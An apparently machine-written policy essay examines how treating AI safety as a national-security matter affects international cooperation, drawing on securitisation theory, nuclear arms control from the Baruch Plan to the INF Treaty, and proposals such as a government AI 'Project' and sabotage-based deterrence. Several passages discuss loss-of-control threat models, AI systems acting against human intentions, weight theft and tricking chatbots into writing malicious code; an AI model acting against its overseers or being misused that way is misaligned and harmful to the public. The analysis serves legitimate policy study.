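# AI safety as national-security policy and its effects on international cooperation

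## What it means to treat AI safety as national security

AI safety is the work of preventing serious harm from artificial intelligence systems, whether the harm comes from accidents, deliberate misuse or loss of human control. Since about 2024, governments and some researchers have increasingly presented this work as a matter of national security and national advantage. In practice, this can mean an intelligence agency tests a new model before the public sees it, or a trade official decides which foreigners may use it.

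Treating AI safety as national security could help or hinder international cooperation. Security agencies have money, legal powers and access to heads of government, so a risk that reaches them may get a serious response sooner. But they also work in secret and sort other countries into allies and adversaries, while much of what safety researchers ask for, such as published test results and outside inspectors, depends on disclosure. Concrete cases can settle more of this than theory can, but they are hard to interpret without clear definitions, because officials use "safety" and "security" loosely and often mean different things by each.

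### Safety and security

Engineers usually use "safety" to mean protection against accidents and "security" to mean protection against people who intend harm. *AI Safety vs. AI Security* (Lin, Sun and Shroff, 2025) applies this distinction to AI with an example from computer networks. Alice sends Bob a message, and noise on the line may corrupt it. She can attach a checksum, a short number computed from the message, which Bob recomputes to see whether anything changed. The checksum is useless against an intelligent enemy, who can alter the message and compute a new checksum to match. Alice then needs a code that depends on a secret key, even though the corrupted message may look the same in both cases.

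AI safety can be defined as a system's ability to avoid causing unintended harm, and AI security as its resilience to intentional attacks on its data, algorithms or operations. A self-driving car can be safe on an ordinary road but vulnerable to remote hacking. A medical system can keep its records secure and still give biased diagnoses.

Misuse is hard to classify as either safety or security. Lin and colleagues treat tricking a chatbot into writing malicious code as a security problem, while the 2025 *International AI Safety Report* counts malicious use under safety. Under the report's broader definition, protection against adversaries is one part of safety, and the dispute over framing is about whether to treat all of safety that way.

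Chinese uses one word, ānquán, for both "safety" and "security", as the Center for AI Policy points out in *AI Safety Is Becoming AI Security* (2025). A translator of a Chinese policy paper has to choose between the two, and the choice can turn a passage about unreliable software into one about foreign spies. Guo and Zhang (2026), in *From Abstract Threats to Institutional Realities*, tried to measure how official texts use the words. They recorded which terms appeared within 15 words of each other in policy documents from the European Union, the United States and China, dated 2023 to 2025. They then scored each pair on a scale where 0 means that the terms appear together as often as chance would predict and 1 means that they appear only together.

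The term closest to "safety" was "health" (0.517) in the European texts and "robustness" (0.383) in the American texts. In the Chinese texts, the term closest to ānquán was "stability" (0.242). Ānquán was the only term in the Chinese network that directly linked technical words such as "model" and "data" to political ones such as "society". Guo and Zhang conclude that the three governments use the same vocabulary to regulate different things, so agreeing on words does not lead them to agree on procedures.

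The European result looks solid, but the American one does not, because "robustness" turned up in only 15 of the overlapping stretches of text. A single appearance of the word would produce that count if a 15-word window moves along one word at a time. In the Chinese texts, "evaluation" (0.226) scored almost as high as "stability", so the scores don't support the claim that ānquán there simply means social order. The results still support the more modest claim that a Chinese and a European official who both sign a sentence about AI safety may have different duties in mind.

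English usage is unsettled too. *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda, lists "taxonomy and language clarification" as a priority, along with technical standards and national deterrence.

### Which risks fit the frame

Treating AI safety as national security means presenting an AI risk as a threat to the state that security institutions should handle with security powers. This framing suits some risks much better than others.

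A national-security approach to AI safety is best suited to the misuse of AI for cyber, chemical or biological attacks, because someone intends the harm and agencies with a mandate to stop that person already exist. *The Securitization of Artificial Intelligence* (Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells, 2025) notes that the US Department of Homeland Security became involved in AI through its office for countering weapons of mass destruction and its cybersecurity agency.

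Theft of model weights fits a national-security framing nearly as well. Weights are the numerical parameters of a trained model, and whoever holds them can run it. Lin and colleagues describe security problems as a meeting of an asset, an adversary and a vulnerability, and a foreign service trying to copy a weights file from a company's servers involves all three. But preventing theft protects the model and only indirectly the public, because a well-guarded model can still be dangerous to the people who use it.

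Loss of control is a situation in which an AI system acts against human intentions and people cannot reliably stop or correct it. The danger starts in a laboratory at home, perhaps in the state's own programme, rather than with a foreign enemy, so deterrence and secrecy do little about it. The Center for AI Policy compared a policy that addresses only misuse to worrying about who flies an airplane while ignoring whether the airplane is safe. Security officials can still take the risk seriously. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells suggest that states may come to share an interest in preserving their monopoly on force if AI becomes harder to control. But addressing the risk requires the unusual step of having a security agency look for danger in the systems its own country is proudest of.

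Treating AI safety as national security usually leaves out bias and harm to workers, because they have no attacker and the damage is spread thinly over many people. When Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute in February 2025, it explicitly excluded bias and freedom of speech from the institute's work. Some people think this improved its focus. But security is hard to separate from these issues. Chris Sestito, who runs the AI security company HiddenLayer, warned in Axios' *Untangling safety from AI security is tough, experts say* against treating problems as purely about bias or purely about content.

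### Three claims under one label

An official who calls AI a national-security matter may be claiming that enemies can use AI against the state, that the state must lead the world in AI, or that advanced AI threatens every state, including the one that builds it. One person can believe all three claims, but they lead to very different policies.

If the worry is misuse, the natural measures are to test models for dangerous capabilities and add safeguards that limit what they will help with. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 mostly concerns misuse, since it named biotechnology, cybersecurity and critical infrastructure among the security risks to address.

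The demand for leadership is better described as competitiveness framing, because its supporters judge every measure by its effect on the national lead. They therefore see a rule that slows a domestic developer as a loss of security, even if it prevents accidents. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells counted 696 references to China in a report by the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, an American advisory body. They coded 10.67 per cent of the report's marked passages as about militarisation and 3.34 per cent as about regulation. In Biden's order, 1.60 per cent were about militarisation and 20.32 per cent about regulation.

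Scientists have done the most to warn about the danger AI poses to every state. In 2023, a statement from the Center for AI Safety listed the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The International Dialogues on AI Safety, a series of scientific meetings, issued statements in Oxford, Beijing and Venice calling for international governance. On this view, a rival government is a necessary partner because an accident in its laboratories would endanger every country.

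Confusion starts when people use evidence for one claim to support another. The risk that a model could help a terrorist make a pathogen is a reason to restrict the model, but it is not by itself a reason to build a stronger one first, although people often offer it as one. In his 2024 essay "Situational Awareness", Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI employee, portrayed the United States as the representative of a free world under threat from China. *Against Aschenbrenner*, an online essay, argues that this story helps bring about the dangerous race he claims only to describe. This is plausible, but showing it would take evidence that governments acted on the story and would otherwise have behaved differently.

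The leadership claim also does not justify refusing all safety work with rivals. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (McGurk, Reuel and Trager, 2025) argues that the risk depends on the area of research, because areas differ in how far joint work would advance dangerous capabilities, expose sensitive information or give a partner an opportunity to do harm.

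### How an issue becomes a security issue

In international relations, the Copenhagen School's theory of securitisation explains how ordinary problems become security problems. Barry Buzan, Ole Wæver and Jaap de Wilde set it out in *Security: A New Framework for Analysis* (1998). In their account, an actor with authority declares that something threatens the survival of a valued object, usually the state. If an audience accepts the declaration, that acceptance justifies exceptional measures that normal politics would not have allowed.

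E-IR's *Securitisation Theory*, a textbook introduction, uses President Hollande's response to the Paris attacks of November 2015 as its example. He declared that France was at war and announced border controls and a state of emergency, and French security forces received controversial new powers at home. In the theory's terms, a declaration that the audience rejects is only a "securitising move".

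A threat can be real and still be securitised. The Islamic State group organised attacks in Europe, and securitisation theory concerns how leaders used those attacks to justify emergency rule. Likewise, someone who describes AI as securitised takes no position on how dangerous it is.

Securitisation theory is weakest in its account of the audience. *‘Securitization’ revisited*, a review of the literature, notes that the theory's founders left unclear who has to agree and how an observer would know that they had. Tony Blair failed to win over public opinion before the invasion of Iraq in 2003 but obtained the formal agreement of Parliament, and the invasion went ahead. A government can therefore have a legal mandate without moral support, and where the subject is state power the mandate matters more. One scholar discussed in the review proposes a change in policy as the sign that securitisation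 has succeeded, but policies change by degrees and nobody has settled how large the change must be.

Security language also comes in a milder form. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells analysed 25 American texts from government, technical organisations and the press, and distinguished a language of threat, with a named adversary and calls for urgent action, from a language of risk, which leads to precaution and regulation. They point out that Biden's requirement for developers of the largest models to report their training and test results resembles ordinary practice in aviation and pharmaceuticals. They think a system in which the state registered and controlled every model above some level of capability would probably need securitisation first. Twenty-five texts from one country can't show how common each language is, but the distinction is useful because an official who mentions national security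 has not necessarily claimed an emergency power.

The rival Paris School thinks the Copenhagen scholars give too much weight to what politicians say. *Security Practices* (Balzacq, Basaran and colleagues, 2010) argues that the everyday work of police, soldiers, customs officers and intelligence staff, and the technologies they use, also shape security. These professionals often talk about normal order and routine without mentioning emergency. They also compete over who should be in charge of a problem. When governments bring the armed forces into counter-terrorism at home, Balzacq and colleagues contend, the arrangement doesn't simply end with the crisis, because by then the organisations' roles have changed.

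Two hypothetical cases show why the disagreement matters. In one country, a minister tells parliament that advanced AI threatens the nation's existence and that the country must act immediately. Newspapers print the speech, but parliament passes no legislation and agencies' powers don't change. In another country, nobody gives a speech, but a department orders AI developers to send the results of dangerous-capability tests to an intelligence agency and to stop publishing them.

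Under the 1998 definition, the speech is at most a securitising move. The order is harder to classify because it contains a strong measure but no public declaration or obvious audience. Some later scholars would count the officials who approved it as the audience, but then almost any internal decision would qualify. For the Paris School, the order is a clear example of security practice.

The Paris reading is the better guide to consequences here. The order prevents outside researchers from reading the test results and may end a foreign partner's access to them, while the speech leaves access unchanged. The speech still matters because a later government may rely on it when asking for new powers. But the speech alone shows only how AI safety is being framed, and any claim about its effects needs other evidence.

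### When the object to protect is humanity

Macrosecuritisation is securitisation in which the thing to protect is humanity, or another group larger than one state. Buzan and Wæver developed the idea in *Macrosecuritisation and security constellations* (2009). The Copenhagen scholars had paid most attention to states and similar groups because such groups easily come to see each other as threats, and because it is hard to find an audience for a danger to the whole world. There is also no world government that could accept the argument and act on it, so macrosecuritisation depends on agreement among the major powers. Nathan Sears, in a 2023 dissertation, attributes past failures to these powers' habit of putting national power ahead of shared survival.

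Scholars disagree about whether such framing is desirable. Wæver himself prefers "desecuritisation", the return of an issue to normal politics. In *Existential security*, Hobson (2023) reads Sears as having a largely positive view of security language as a way to make governments pay attention to existential risks.

National and global framings of AI safety need not conflict. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells give the example of a state that fears AI-assisted biological weapons and therefore requires safeguards in models and tighter screening of orders for synthetic DNA. These measures protect the state itself and also make other countries safer. Even measures driven by rivalry can have this effect. If the United States made its companies guard their model weights against China, terrorists would also find the weights harder to get. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells cite biological weapons as a precedent,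 since states dismantled their programmes for national-security reasons and negotiated a convention afterwards.

They also describe the opposite path, in which a state that sees AI mainly as a source of military advantage has reason to militarise it and to be less cautious in order to move faster. In the extreme case, a country that expected a rival to gain an insurmountable lead might attack the rival's data centres. On their account, the path depends less on whose security a government invokes than on which danger it has in mind and which measures it takes. A government has much more to discuss with its rivals if it mainly fears the technology than if it mainly fears losing to them. Their AI examples are hypothetical, so this is a prediction to test against the cases.

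### What to ask of each case

The same questions apply to every case:

- Who used the security frame, and which of the three claims were they making?
- Which legal or institutional power did the frame unlock, if any? A new name or a speech counts for less here than a budget, an exemption from a law or an export control (a legal restriction on giving a good, software or technology to foreign countries or foreign nationals).
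- What happened to openness, meaning the publication of research, test results or weights?
- What happened to coordination among allies, including joint testing and common standards?
- What happened to outside oversight, meaning scrutiny of a developer or a government by a body it does not control, such as a foreign regulator, an independent auditor, a court or an international inspector?

The three effects can move in different directions. If two close allies begin to exchange classified test results, they coordinate more, but everyone else learns less. Less openness doesn't always mean less safety, as the example of weights shows.

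It is harder to show that the national-security framing caused any of these effects than to observe them, because other things changed in the same period. AI models became much more capable, and a government that learns that a model can find flaws in critical software might restrict it however its ministers describe AI safety. Britain changed government in July 2024 and the United States in January 2025. Trade policy also shifted, and officials who want to use a national-security statute for commercial leverage have to justify their actions in national-security terms.

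It can be hard to tell whether governments are treating AI safety as national security or acting for other reasons. Axios reported that in February 2025 the United States and Britain declined to sign an international declaration on AI at a summit in Paris, Britain renamed its AI safety institute, and the American institute faced possible staff cuts. A security frame might explain all of these events, but so might the new American administration's preference for growth over regulation, together with the British government's wish to stay close to that administration.

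The textual evidence has the same defect, because the commission report that Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells compare with Biden's order came from a different kind of body, in a different year, under a different president. They consider both the institution and the administration as explanations and call the evidence on the administration inconclusive. Guo and Zhang suggest that coordination may instead fail because governments regulate different things, in which case it would have failed under any framing. Sestito told Axios that efforts up to then had been largely ineffective. If he is right, a new framing could not have done much damage.

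Some kinds of evidence help show whether security language caused a policy change. If a restriction came before the security language, the language did not cause it. The legal basis that officials cite shows whether they needed a security power or could have used an ordinary one. Comparing governments that faced the same model at the same time rules out capability as an explanation, but not domestic politics. If allies stop sharing AI test results and also withdraw from joint work on unrelated subjects, a general political quarrel is the more likely cause.

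## Nuclear control after 1945, from the Baruch Plan to inspections

In 1946 the United States and the Soviet Union could not agree on how to control the atomic bomb. Four decades later they let each other's inspectors into their missile bases. People who call for an AI "Manhattan Project" and those who want an international AI agency both cite this history, usually different parts of it. Officials treated the bomb as a national-security matter throughout, so that alone can't explain why they failed to reach agreement at first and succeeded later.

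### Why the first American plan rejected inspection alone

In January 1946 the United Nations set up an Atomic Energy Commission and asked it for proposals to eliminate atomic weapons. To prepare the American position, a State Department committee under Dean Acheson turned to a board of consultants led by David Lilienthal, who ran a large public power company. In its report, which Atomic Archive reproduces as *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report*, the board unanimously rejected the obvious plan, in which countries would promise not to build bombs and inspectors would check that they kept the promise.

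The board rejected relying on inspections alone mainly because civilian and military atomic work follow nearly the same steps, so a lawful plant could quietly turn to making bomb material. It cited an estimate that one diffusion plant, which separates the explosive form of uranium from the common form, would need 300 inspectors. They would have to question staff of every rank and keep track of where scientists worked, and the board expected Americans to resent this as much as anyone. It doubted that good experts would take such dreary jobs. Inspectors who did no research of their own would also miss methods they didn't know about. As long as governments ran the plants, each would suspect the others of cheating, which would give it a reason to cheat first.

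The board therefore proposed to take the dangerous work away from governments. An international Atomic Development Authority would own or lease every useful deposit of uranium and thorium, according to the chapter on its functions at Atomic Archive, and would run the plants that made bomb material. This would make inspection much easier, because anyone else who mined uranium or operated such a plant would be breaking the rules, whatever purpose they claimed. The Authority would spread its plants around the world. If a government seized the ones on its territory, the others would notice and have time to respond, so the plan offered warning of an atomic attack rather than a guarantee against one.

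The board based much of this case on American security. It expected the American monopoly to end within five to twenty years, and it thought a country reluctant to strike first would fare badly in a world of surprise attacks. It also considered secrecy dangerous in itself, since hidden national programmes would keep every government afraid. This national-security argument led to a proposal for more openness and outside oversight than any major power has accepted since.

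### Baruch's additions and the Soviet refusal

President Truman chose Bernard Baruch, a financier who had advised earlier presidents, to present the plan. According to Los Alamos National Laboratory, Truman trusted Baruch to defend American interests and refused to give up American bombs without a guarantee that the Soviet Union could not build its own. Baruch spoke to the UN commission on 14 June 1946. The text in Atomic Archive's *The Baruch Plan* (1946) shows that he kept the international Authority but put much more weight on punishment. Breaking the rules would be an international crime, and no great power could use its Security Council veto to protect an offender. Baruch argued that a government that seized one of the Authority's plants might have a bomb within 12 months, leaving little time for debate.

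The audience applauded, but Time's *International Faces to the Sun* reported that delegates privately called the veto clause "unrealistic". Andrei Gromyko, the Soviet representative, replied with a draft treaty that would outlaw atomic weapons first. As printed in a newspaper that month (National Library of New Zealand, *Russian Views on Atomic Energy*), the draft required governments to destroy their existing bombs within three months and pass laws against violations within six. The Security Council would handle any sanctions, so the Soviet Union would keep its veto over them. Another press report, Papers Past's *Atomic Energy Control*, said Gromyko also thought the Americans greatly exaggerated the value of inspection.

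Soviet delegates had a stronger argument about who would run the Authority. They called it an international trust that the United States would dominate through its reliable voting majority, according to a New Zealand account of the debates, available from the National Library of New Zealand. The commission's vote on 30 December 1946 supported their claim. It adopted its report, including Baruch's ban on the veto, by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, according to the newspaper report in Columbia Journalism School's *1946*.

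The two sides also disagreed about when the United States would give up its bombs. Baruch wanted a working system of control in place before the United States began reducing its arsenal in stages. According to Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project*, the Soviet government maintained that fair talks were impossible while one side could threaten the other with atomic weapons. If the United States disarmed first, it would lose its deterrent before anyone could check what the Soviet Union was building. If controls came first, the Soviet Union would have to admit surveyors and stop its own bomb project while the American arsenal still existed.

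Stages are meant to solve this kind of problem by splitting a large risk into small ones, but the American stages could not do so because the two countries started from such different positions. Lilienthal's board had pointed out that the existing plants would stay on American soil throughout (Atomic Archive, section on the transition). The United States would therefore still be ahead if the plan collapsed halfway, which reassured American senators but alarmed Soviet planners.

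Different wording or a softer veto clause probably would not have saved the plan. According to the University of Maryland's *Baruch Plan for International Control of Atomic Energy*, documents from Stalin's papers suggest that he and his foreign minister, Molotov, followed the talks closely but did not necessarily believe an agreement was possible or desirable. Washington also had fears, because American troops were going home while Soviet troops remained in Europe, and the bomb looked like the only counterweight. The plan was dead by early 1947, according to OSTI's *International Control*, an American official history, and both countries continued their weapons programs. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949, sooner than the board's shortest estimate.

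### The break with Britain

While Baruch was offering to share atomic knowledge internationally, Congress was preparing a law to restrict it. Truman signed the Atomic Energy Act, known as the McMahon Act after its Senate sponsor, on 1 August 1946. The act gave control of atomic work to a civilian commission and created a legal category called "restricted data", which covered almost everything about bombs, bomb material and atomic power. Officials could no longer pass such data to foreign governments, and the maximum penalty for disclosing it to harm the United States was death.

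Congress made no exception for Britain, although British scientists had helped build the bomb. The two governments had merged their work under the Quebec Agreement of 1943, and in 1944 Roosevelt and Churchill had agreed to continue full collaboration after the war. Both agreements were secret, and most members of Congress did not know about them. A Soviet spy ring had been discovered in Canada, and the British physicist Alan Nunn May had confessed to passing it atomic secrets, which made it easier to argue that allies were a security risk.

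The law did not keep Britain from getting the bomb. In January 1947 a small group of ministers secretly decided to build one, partly because they could no longer count on American help and partly because they thought a great power should have one. Britain tested its first bomb off the coast of Australia in October 1952, after spending years and scarce money working out much that the United States already knew.

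Congress allowed some exchange of information from 1954, but full cooperation on weapons began only in 1958. By then the Soviet Union had launched Sputnik, which shook American confidence, and Britain had tested a hydrogen bomb. Congress amended the law to let the government share weapon designs with allies that had already made substantial progress of their own, a condition only Britain met. The two countries signed a Mutual Defence Agreement in July 1958. Although the law was meant to stop the spread of weapons, Britain regained access only after showing that it could build them without American help.

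This ban is the closest nuclear parallel to the American export control of June 2026, which denied new AI models to allies. Both rules were written with enemies in mind but also applied to friends. Fear of a common enemy helped end the nuclear ban, so security framing contributed both to breaking the partnership and to repairing it.

### How rivals came to accept limits

President Eisenhower revived the idea of international control in his 1953 "Atoms for Peace" speech, which led to the creation of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) in 1957. The IAEA is much weaker than the Authority proposed in 1946. Governments own their reactors and fuel, and the agency audits their records and inspects their sites to detect diversion to weapons. Lilienthal's board had rejected such an arrangement as inadequate, and it was partly right. After the Gulf War of 1991, inspectors found that Iraq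 had run a secret weapons programme while the IAEA was checking its declared sites. The agency then gained wider powers in countries that agreed to them.

The next step came after October 1962, when the United States and the Soviet Union came close to nuclear war over Soviet missiles in Cuba. Within a year they had installed a direct line between their capitals and, together with Britain, signed a treaty banning nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water. They left out underground tests because they could not agree on inspections. The United States wanted about seven a year on Soviet territory, and the Soviet Union offered three. Each side could detect the banned tests from outside the other's territory, so it could check compliance without having to trust the other.

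Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, countries without nuclear weapons promised not to acquire them and to accept IAEA inspection. The five countries that already had them promised only to negotiate towards disarmament. The United States and the Soviet Union could cooperate because neither wanted more nuclear powers, and the Soviets were especially opposed to a nuclear-armed West Germany. President Kennedy had warned in 1963 that there might be fifteen or twenty nuclear powers by 1975, but there are nine today. American guarantees to allies also helped limit the spread, but it is hard to call the treaty a failure. It is unequal, however, because the states with nuclear weapons accepted less oversight than those without them.

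By the early 1970s the two superpowers had roughly equal forces. Parity removed much of the problem that had ruined the Baruch Plan, because both now had something to give up and neither could expect to win an arms race quickly. Satellites also let each count the other's missile silos without entering its territory. The agreements of 1972 relied on this monitoring, and each government promised not to interfere with the other's satellites.

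On-site inspection came with the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987, under which both sides gave up all their ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres. They exchanged lists of where the missiles were, and inspectors visited the bases and watched the weapons being destroyed. Each country also stationed inspectors outside one of the other's missile factories for up to 13 years. By 1991 the two sides had destroyed 2,692 missiles.

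The Soviet government had resisted such inspections for decades, and Mikhail Gorbachev's decision to accept them was as important as any technical advance. American negotiators had demanded inspections at almost any suspicious site, but they retreated once the Soviet Union looked willing to accept them, because the same rule would have let Soviet inspectors into sensitive American facilities. Lilienthal's board had predicted that reaction 41 years earlier.

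Governments signed these agreements for reasons of national security, because a limit on both sides made them safer than a race and they could verify compliance on terms they would accept. Such agreements are still fragile. The United States withdrew from the INF Treaty in 2019 after accusing Russia of testing a banned missile.

### Sears on why great powers fail to protect humanity

In his doctoral dissertation, the political scientist Nathan Sears offered a general explanation of why states so often fail at macrosecuritisation, the treatment of a danger as a threat to all humanity. According to the abstract reprinted in the memorial post *Nathan A. Sears (1987-2023)*, he studied attempts at international control of atomic energy from 1942 to 1946, the negotiation of the Biological Weapons Convention from 1968 to 1972, and AI from 2014 onward.

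In each case Sears looked for two competing stories among the great powers, one in which the technology threatens humanity and one in which a rival threatens the nation. He proposed that three conditions determine which story prevails: how stable the balance of power is, how much influence the groups promoting each story have at home, and what political leaders believe about the danger. When the conditions favour the national story, fear of the rival outweighs fear of the technology and cooperation fails.

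The events of 1946 fit this account well. Baruch told delegates that they represented the peoples of the world, but Truman would not disarm without guarantees and Stalin pressed on with his own bomb. The later agreements are harder to fit. Sears knew about them, and part of his puzzle, as Belfield (2023) explains in *Nathan Sears*, was why great powers had acted together on nuclear proliferation and biological weapons but not on atomic energy or climate change. But Soviet and American leaders still feared each other when they signed the test ban. They also feared nuclear war, and the ban reduced both dangers.

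Haydn Belfield, a Cambridge researcher who knew Sears, raised two objections of this kind. He doubted that the Biological Weapons Convention should count as a success, since the Soviet Union signed it and then built the largest biological weapons programme in history. He also suggested that the superpowers' 1972 agreement to limit anti-ballistic missiles was an excellent example of great-power cooperation. The first objection is more damaging because the convention comes closest to success among the three main cases, and a comparison without a clear success can't show what success requires.

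It is also hard to tell whether the national story causes failure or only accompanies it. An unstable balance of power could make leaders both talk about rivals and refuse inspectors, in which case changing how they talk would achieve little. A good test would measure how leaders described a danger before anyone knew whether the talks would succeed. Uchaev and Kvartalnov (2024), in *Obstacles to Macrosecuritization of Global Threats*, regard existing explanations of these failures as ad hoc and look instead at how people think about time when told that humanity's future may be finite.

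Others question whether the two stories are opposites. Lewis-Jones (2025), in *Addressing humanity's failure to establish existential security*, calls national and existential security "often intertwined", since no nation survives the collapse of civilisation. In a critique of an earlier article by Sears, Hobson and Olaf Corry warn that a powerful state can use the story Sears preferred to present its own interests as those of humanity. Soviet delegates said much the same about the Baruch Plan, and an appeal to humanity is unlikely to persuade a rival who expects to be outvoted.

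Sears's thesis works best as a warning about the early years of a technology, when one side is ahead and nobody can verify much. *Macrosecuritisation failure and technological lock-in* (2026), which builds on his work, explains why those years matter. *My new article on how x-risky technology gets locked in* argues that people in 1945 disagreed about whether the bomb threatened humanity at all. Truman only half accepted the case for international control, and Stalin seems never to have considered it. By the time the danger was obvious, armies and alliances had come to depend on the weapons, which made them very hard to give up.

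### Where the comparison with AI fails

The American government owned its bombs and the plants that made them, so it could offer to hand them over. Most frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI systems of their time, are built by private companies with investors, and with customers who expect to use the models. A government that wanted to put AI under an international authority would first have to take control of its own industry. Even ordinary inspection would expose commercial as well as military secrets.

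Nuclear control also depends on physical material. Baruch called control of uranium and thorium a keystone of his plan because nobody can make a bomb without them. Inspectors can weigh uranium and compare the amount with the records. AI has no equivalent material. Advanced chips come closest, since a large training run needs thousands of them. But the same chips also do ordinary commercial work, and inspectors cannot tell what a company is training by counting them.

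AI models are also harder to control because they can be copied. American and Soviet inspectors who watched a missile being crushed knew that there was one fewer, but a company that deletes a model's weights in front of an inspector may have another copy elsewhere. Copying also makes theft harder to detect. Lilienthal's board relied on the seizure of a plant being visible and leaving other countries months to act. A thief could copy a model in much less time, and its owner might never notice because the original would still be in place.

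The incentives also differ in a way that could make cooperation easier. A country that secretly built a bomb gained a weapon it could control. Losing control of an AI system would endanger its builder too, so a government has a selfish reason not to build a reckless one in secret, but only if its leaders believe in the danger. People still disagree about whether advanced AI would escape human control, whereas in 1946 nobody doubted that the bomb worked.

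Some people expect the danger from AI to pass once researchers learn to make advanced systems pursue the goals people intend, whereas nuclear weapons remain dangerous for as long as they exist. The lock-in article casts doubt on this difference. Alignment may be a long and messy process, and a solution may not last. Each new step might then look profitable and fairly safe to the people taking it even if the risk over many steps was high, a trade-off governments have accepted with nuclear weapons for eighty years.

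## Proposals to run AI safety as a national-security programme

Three proposals from 2024 and 2025 would make the national-security state responsible for AI safety. Leopold Aschenbrenner predicted a new Manhattan Project in his essay "Situational Awareness". A group writing for the Hoover Institution, an American think tank, wanted something closer to a wartime alliance for studying enemy weapons. Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang took nuclear deterrence as their model in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025). The proposals differ on whether the state's responsibility includes building the most powerful system first.

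### Three programmes

Aschenbrenner set out his plan in two chapters of the essay, *The Free World Must Prevail* and *The Project*. He expected AI to match human researchers within a few years and then speed up its own development until it became superintelligence, or AI much smarter than people. He thought the US government would be running the work in some form by 2027 or 2028. The leading laboratories would merge more or less voluntarily, Congress would spend trillions on chips and power, and a few hundred researchers would move to a guarded site. The state would not have to own the companies, and he compared the likely arrangement to the Defense Department's dealings with Boeing or Lockheed Martin. He called this a forecast, but he also wrote that it was the only sane option.

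The project would improve safety by keeping rivals from stealing the models. A lead over China would also let the United States slow down if a system looked hard to control. Once ahead, it and its allies would enforce safety rules on everyone else, much as Aschenbrenner thought Washington had done with nuclear technology.

In November 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do most mental work as well as people. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) observed that the idea had not yet had much influence on military or industrial policy. The date Aschenbrenner forecast has not passed, but *Aschenbrenner's Receipts*, an online review of his forecasts, finds them more convincing on computing and energy than on politics. He had expected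 a security response, but the review points to commercial deals and looser export controls instead.

*Defense Against the AI Dark Arts* (Zelikow, Cuéllar and colleagues, Hoover Institution, 2024) takes no position on when AGI will arrive. It argues that governments should find out what the worst people in the world could do with the most advanced models, and what might happen if people lost control of one. It calls this work a "base camp" and leaves open whether governments should go on to the "summit" by pursuing AGI themselves.

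Zelikow and colleagues proposed that governments and companies go well beyond testing commercial products and deliberately build models able to do terrible harm, so that defenders would know what to look for. They proposed this because a hostile state could train a model on its own military data to do things that no company would want to sell. They compared the work to vaccine research, which often requires scientists to handle dangerous pathogens, and wanted similar safeguards. If one of these models were stolen, it might be more dangerous than any commercial model.

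One proposal sorts partners into three groups of increasing size. The smallest would do secret threat testing, starting with the United States and Britain. Canada, Australia and New Zealand, the other members of the Five Eyes intelligence alliance, would not join automatically. The second group would bring together countries that supply chips and equipment, and China could join it after setting up an AI safety institute. The largest would share scientific findings, as the *International AI Safety Report* already does with Chinese participation.

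Companies would stay private, and civilian institutes would keep the lead in testing. Zelikow and colleagues favoured this arrangement because the habits and laws of national-security work tend to obstruct cooperation between countries. They also thought that AI researchers, who come from many countries, would have to believe their work made more than one country safer. So even people close to the American security establishment expected that treating AI safety as a national-security matter would damage international cooperation unless the programme was designed to prevent this.

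Schmidt, a former head of Google, helped write the Hoover paper too. *Superintelligence Strategy* combines deterrence with efforts to keep dangerous AI away from terrorists and to strengthen the national economy and armed forces. Under the deterrence plan, if one state tried to gain dominance through AI, its rivals would threaten to sabotage the project, perhaps by cyberattack or, in the extreme case, by striking its data centres. Each government would refrain from trying because it expected sabotage.

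Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang were trying to prevent a race. They warn, in a passage quoted in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026), that officials afraid of falling behind might accept a double-digit risk of losing control. But sabotage may not work. Rendall and colleagues doubt that cyberattacks would be enough, and they find it hard to imagine the United States or China going to war with a nuclear-armed rival over work that looks harmless. They think either might take the risk if the rival were clearly about to gain a decisive advantage. The threat of war would then be most believable during a crisis, when misjudging the rival's progress would do the most damage.

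### The argument they share

Behind these programmes is a general argument for treating AI safety as national security, which runs roughly as follows:

- Advanced AI may decide the balance of power.
- Companies cannot protect model weights from determined states.
- Only governments have the weapons knowledge and intelligence that serious testing needs.
- A lead over rivals buys time for safety.
- Rivals bargain only with the strong.

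The Hoover programme could survive without the claims about leads and bargaining, but Aschenbrenner's could not.

### AI and the balance of power

Aschenbrenner used the 1991 Gulf War to show what a technological lead can do. The American-led coalition barely matched Iraq in troops and tanks, but by his estimate its weapons were 20 to 30 years ahead. The coalition won the ground war in 100 hours and lost 292 people, compared with 20,000 to 50,000 Iraqi dead. If AI compressed a century of military progress into less than a decade, he argued, a lead of one to three years could create a similar gap. He thought such a lead could even let a country defeat a nuclear power, because better sensors might find hidden submarines and robot factories could build thousands of interceptors.

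James Fearon, a political scientist whom Rendall and colleagues cite, thinks countermeasures could protect nuclear forces even against superintelligence. Katzke and Futerman point out that if AI improved gradually, other states could keep up with projects of their own or step in before anyone gained a decisive advantage. But even a modest chance that AI will upset the military balance justifies paying for testing and defences, so Zelikow and colleagues could leave the question of AGI open.

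Katzke and Futerman argue that even if superintelligence could overpower any army, that would not be enough to justify racing to build it. A nuclear-armed rival would see the project as a threat to its existence and might attack before it was finished. The system would also endanger the country that built it if people lost control of it. Only a very rapid jump in ability would produce such a military advantage, and a jump that rapid would leave little time to develop methods of control.

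They see three ways a country might race to superintelligence without a serious risk of war, but none does much to support Aschenbrenner's argument. The rival might not understand what superintelligence means, but then there would be no race. The country might hide its progress, though enormous data centres are hard to hide. Or the rival might hold back from attacking because it expected to win, in which case the race would be too close to leave any time for safety.

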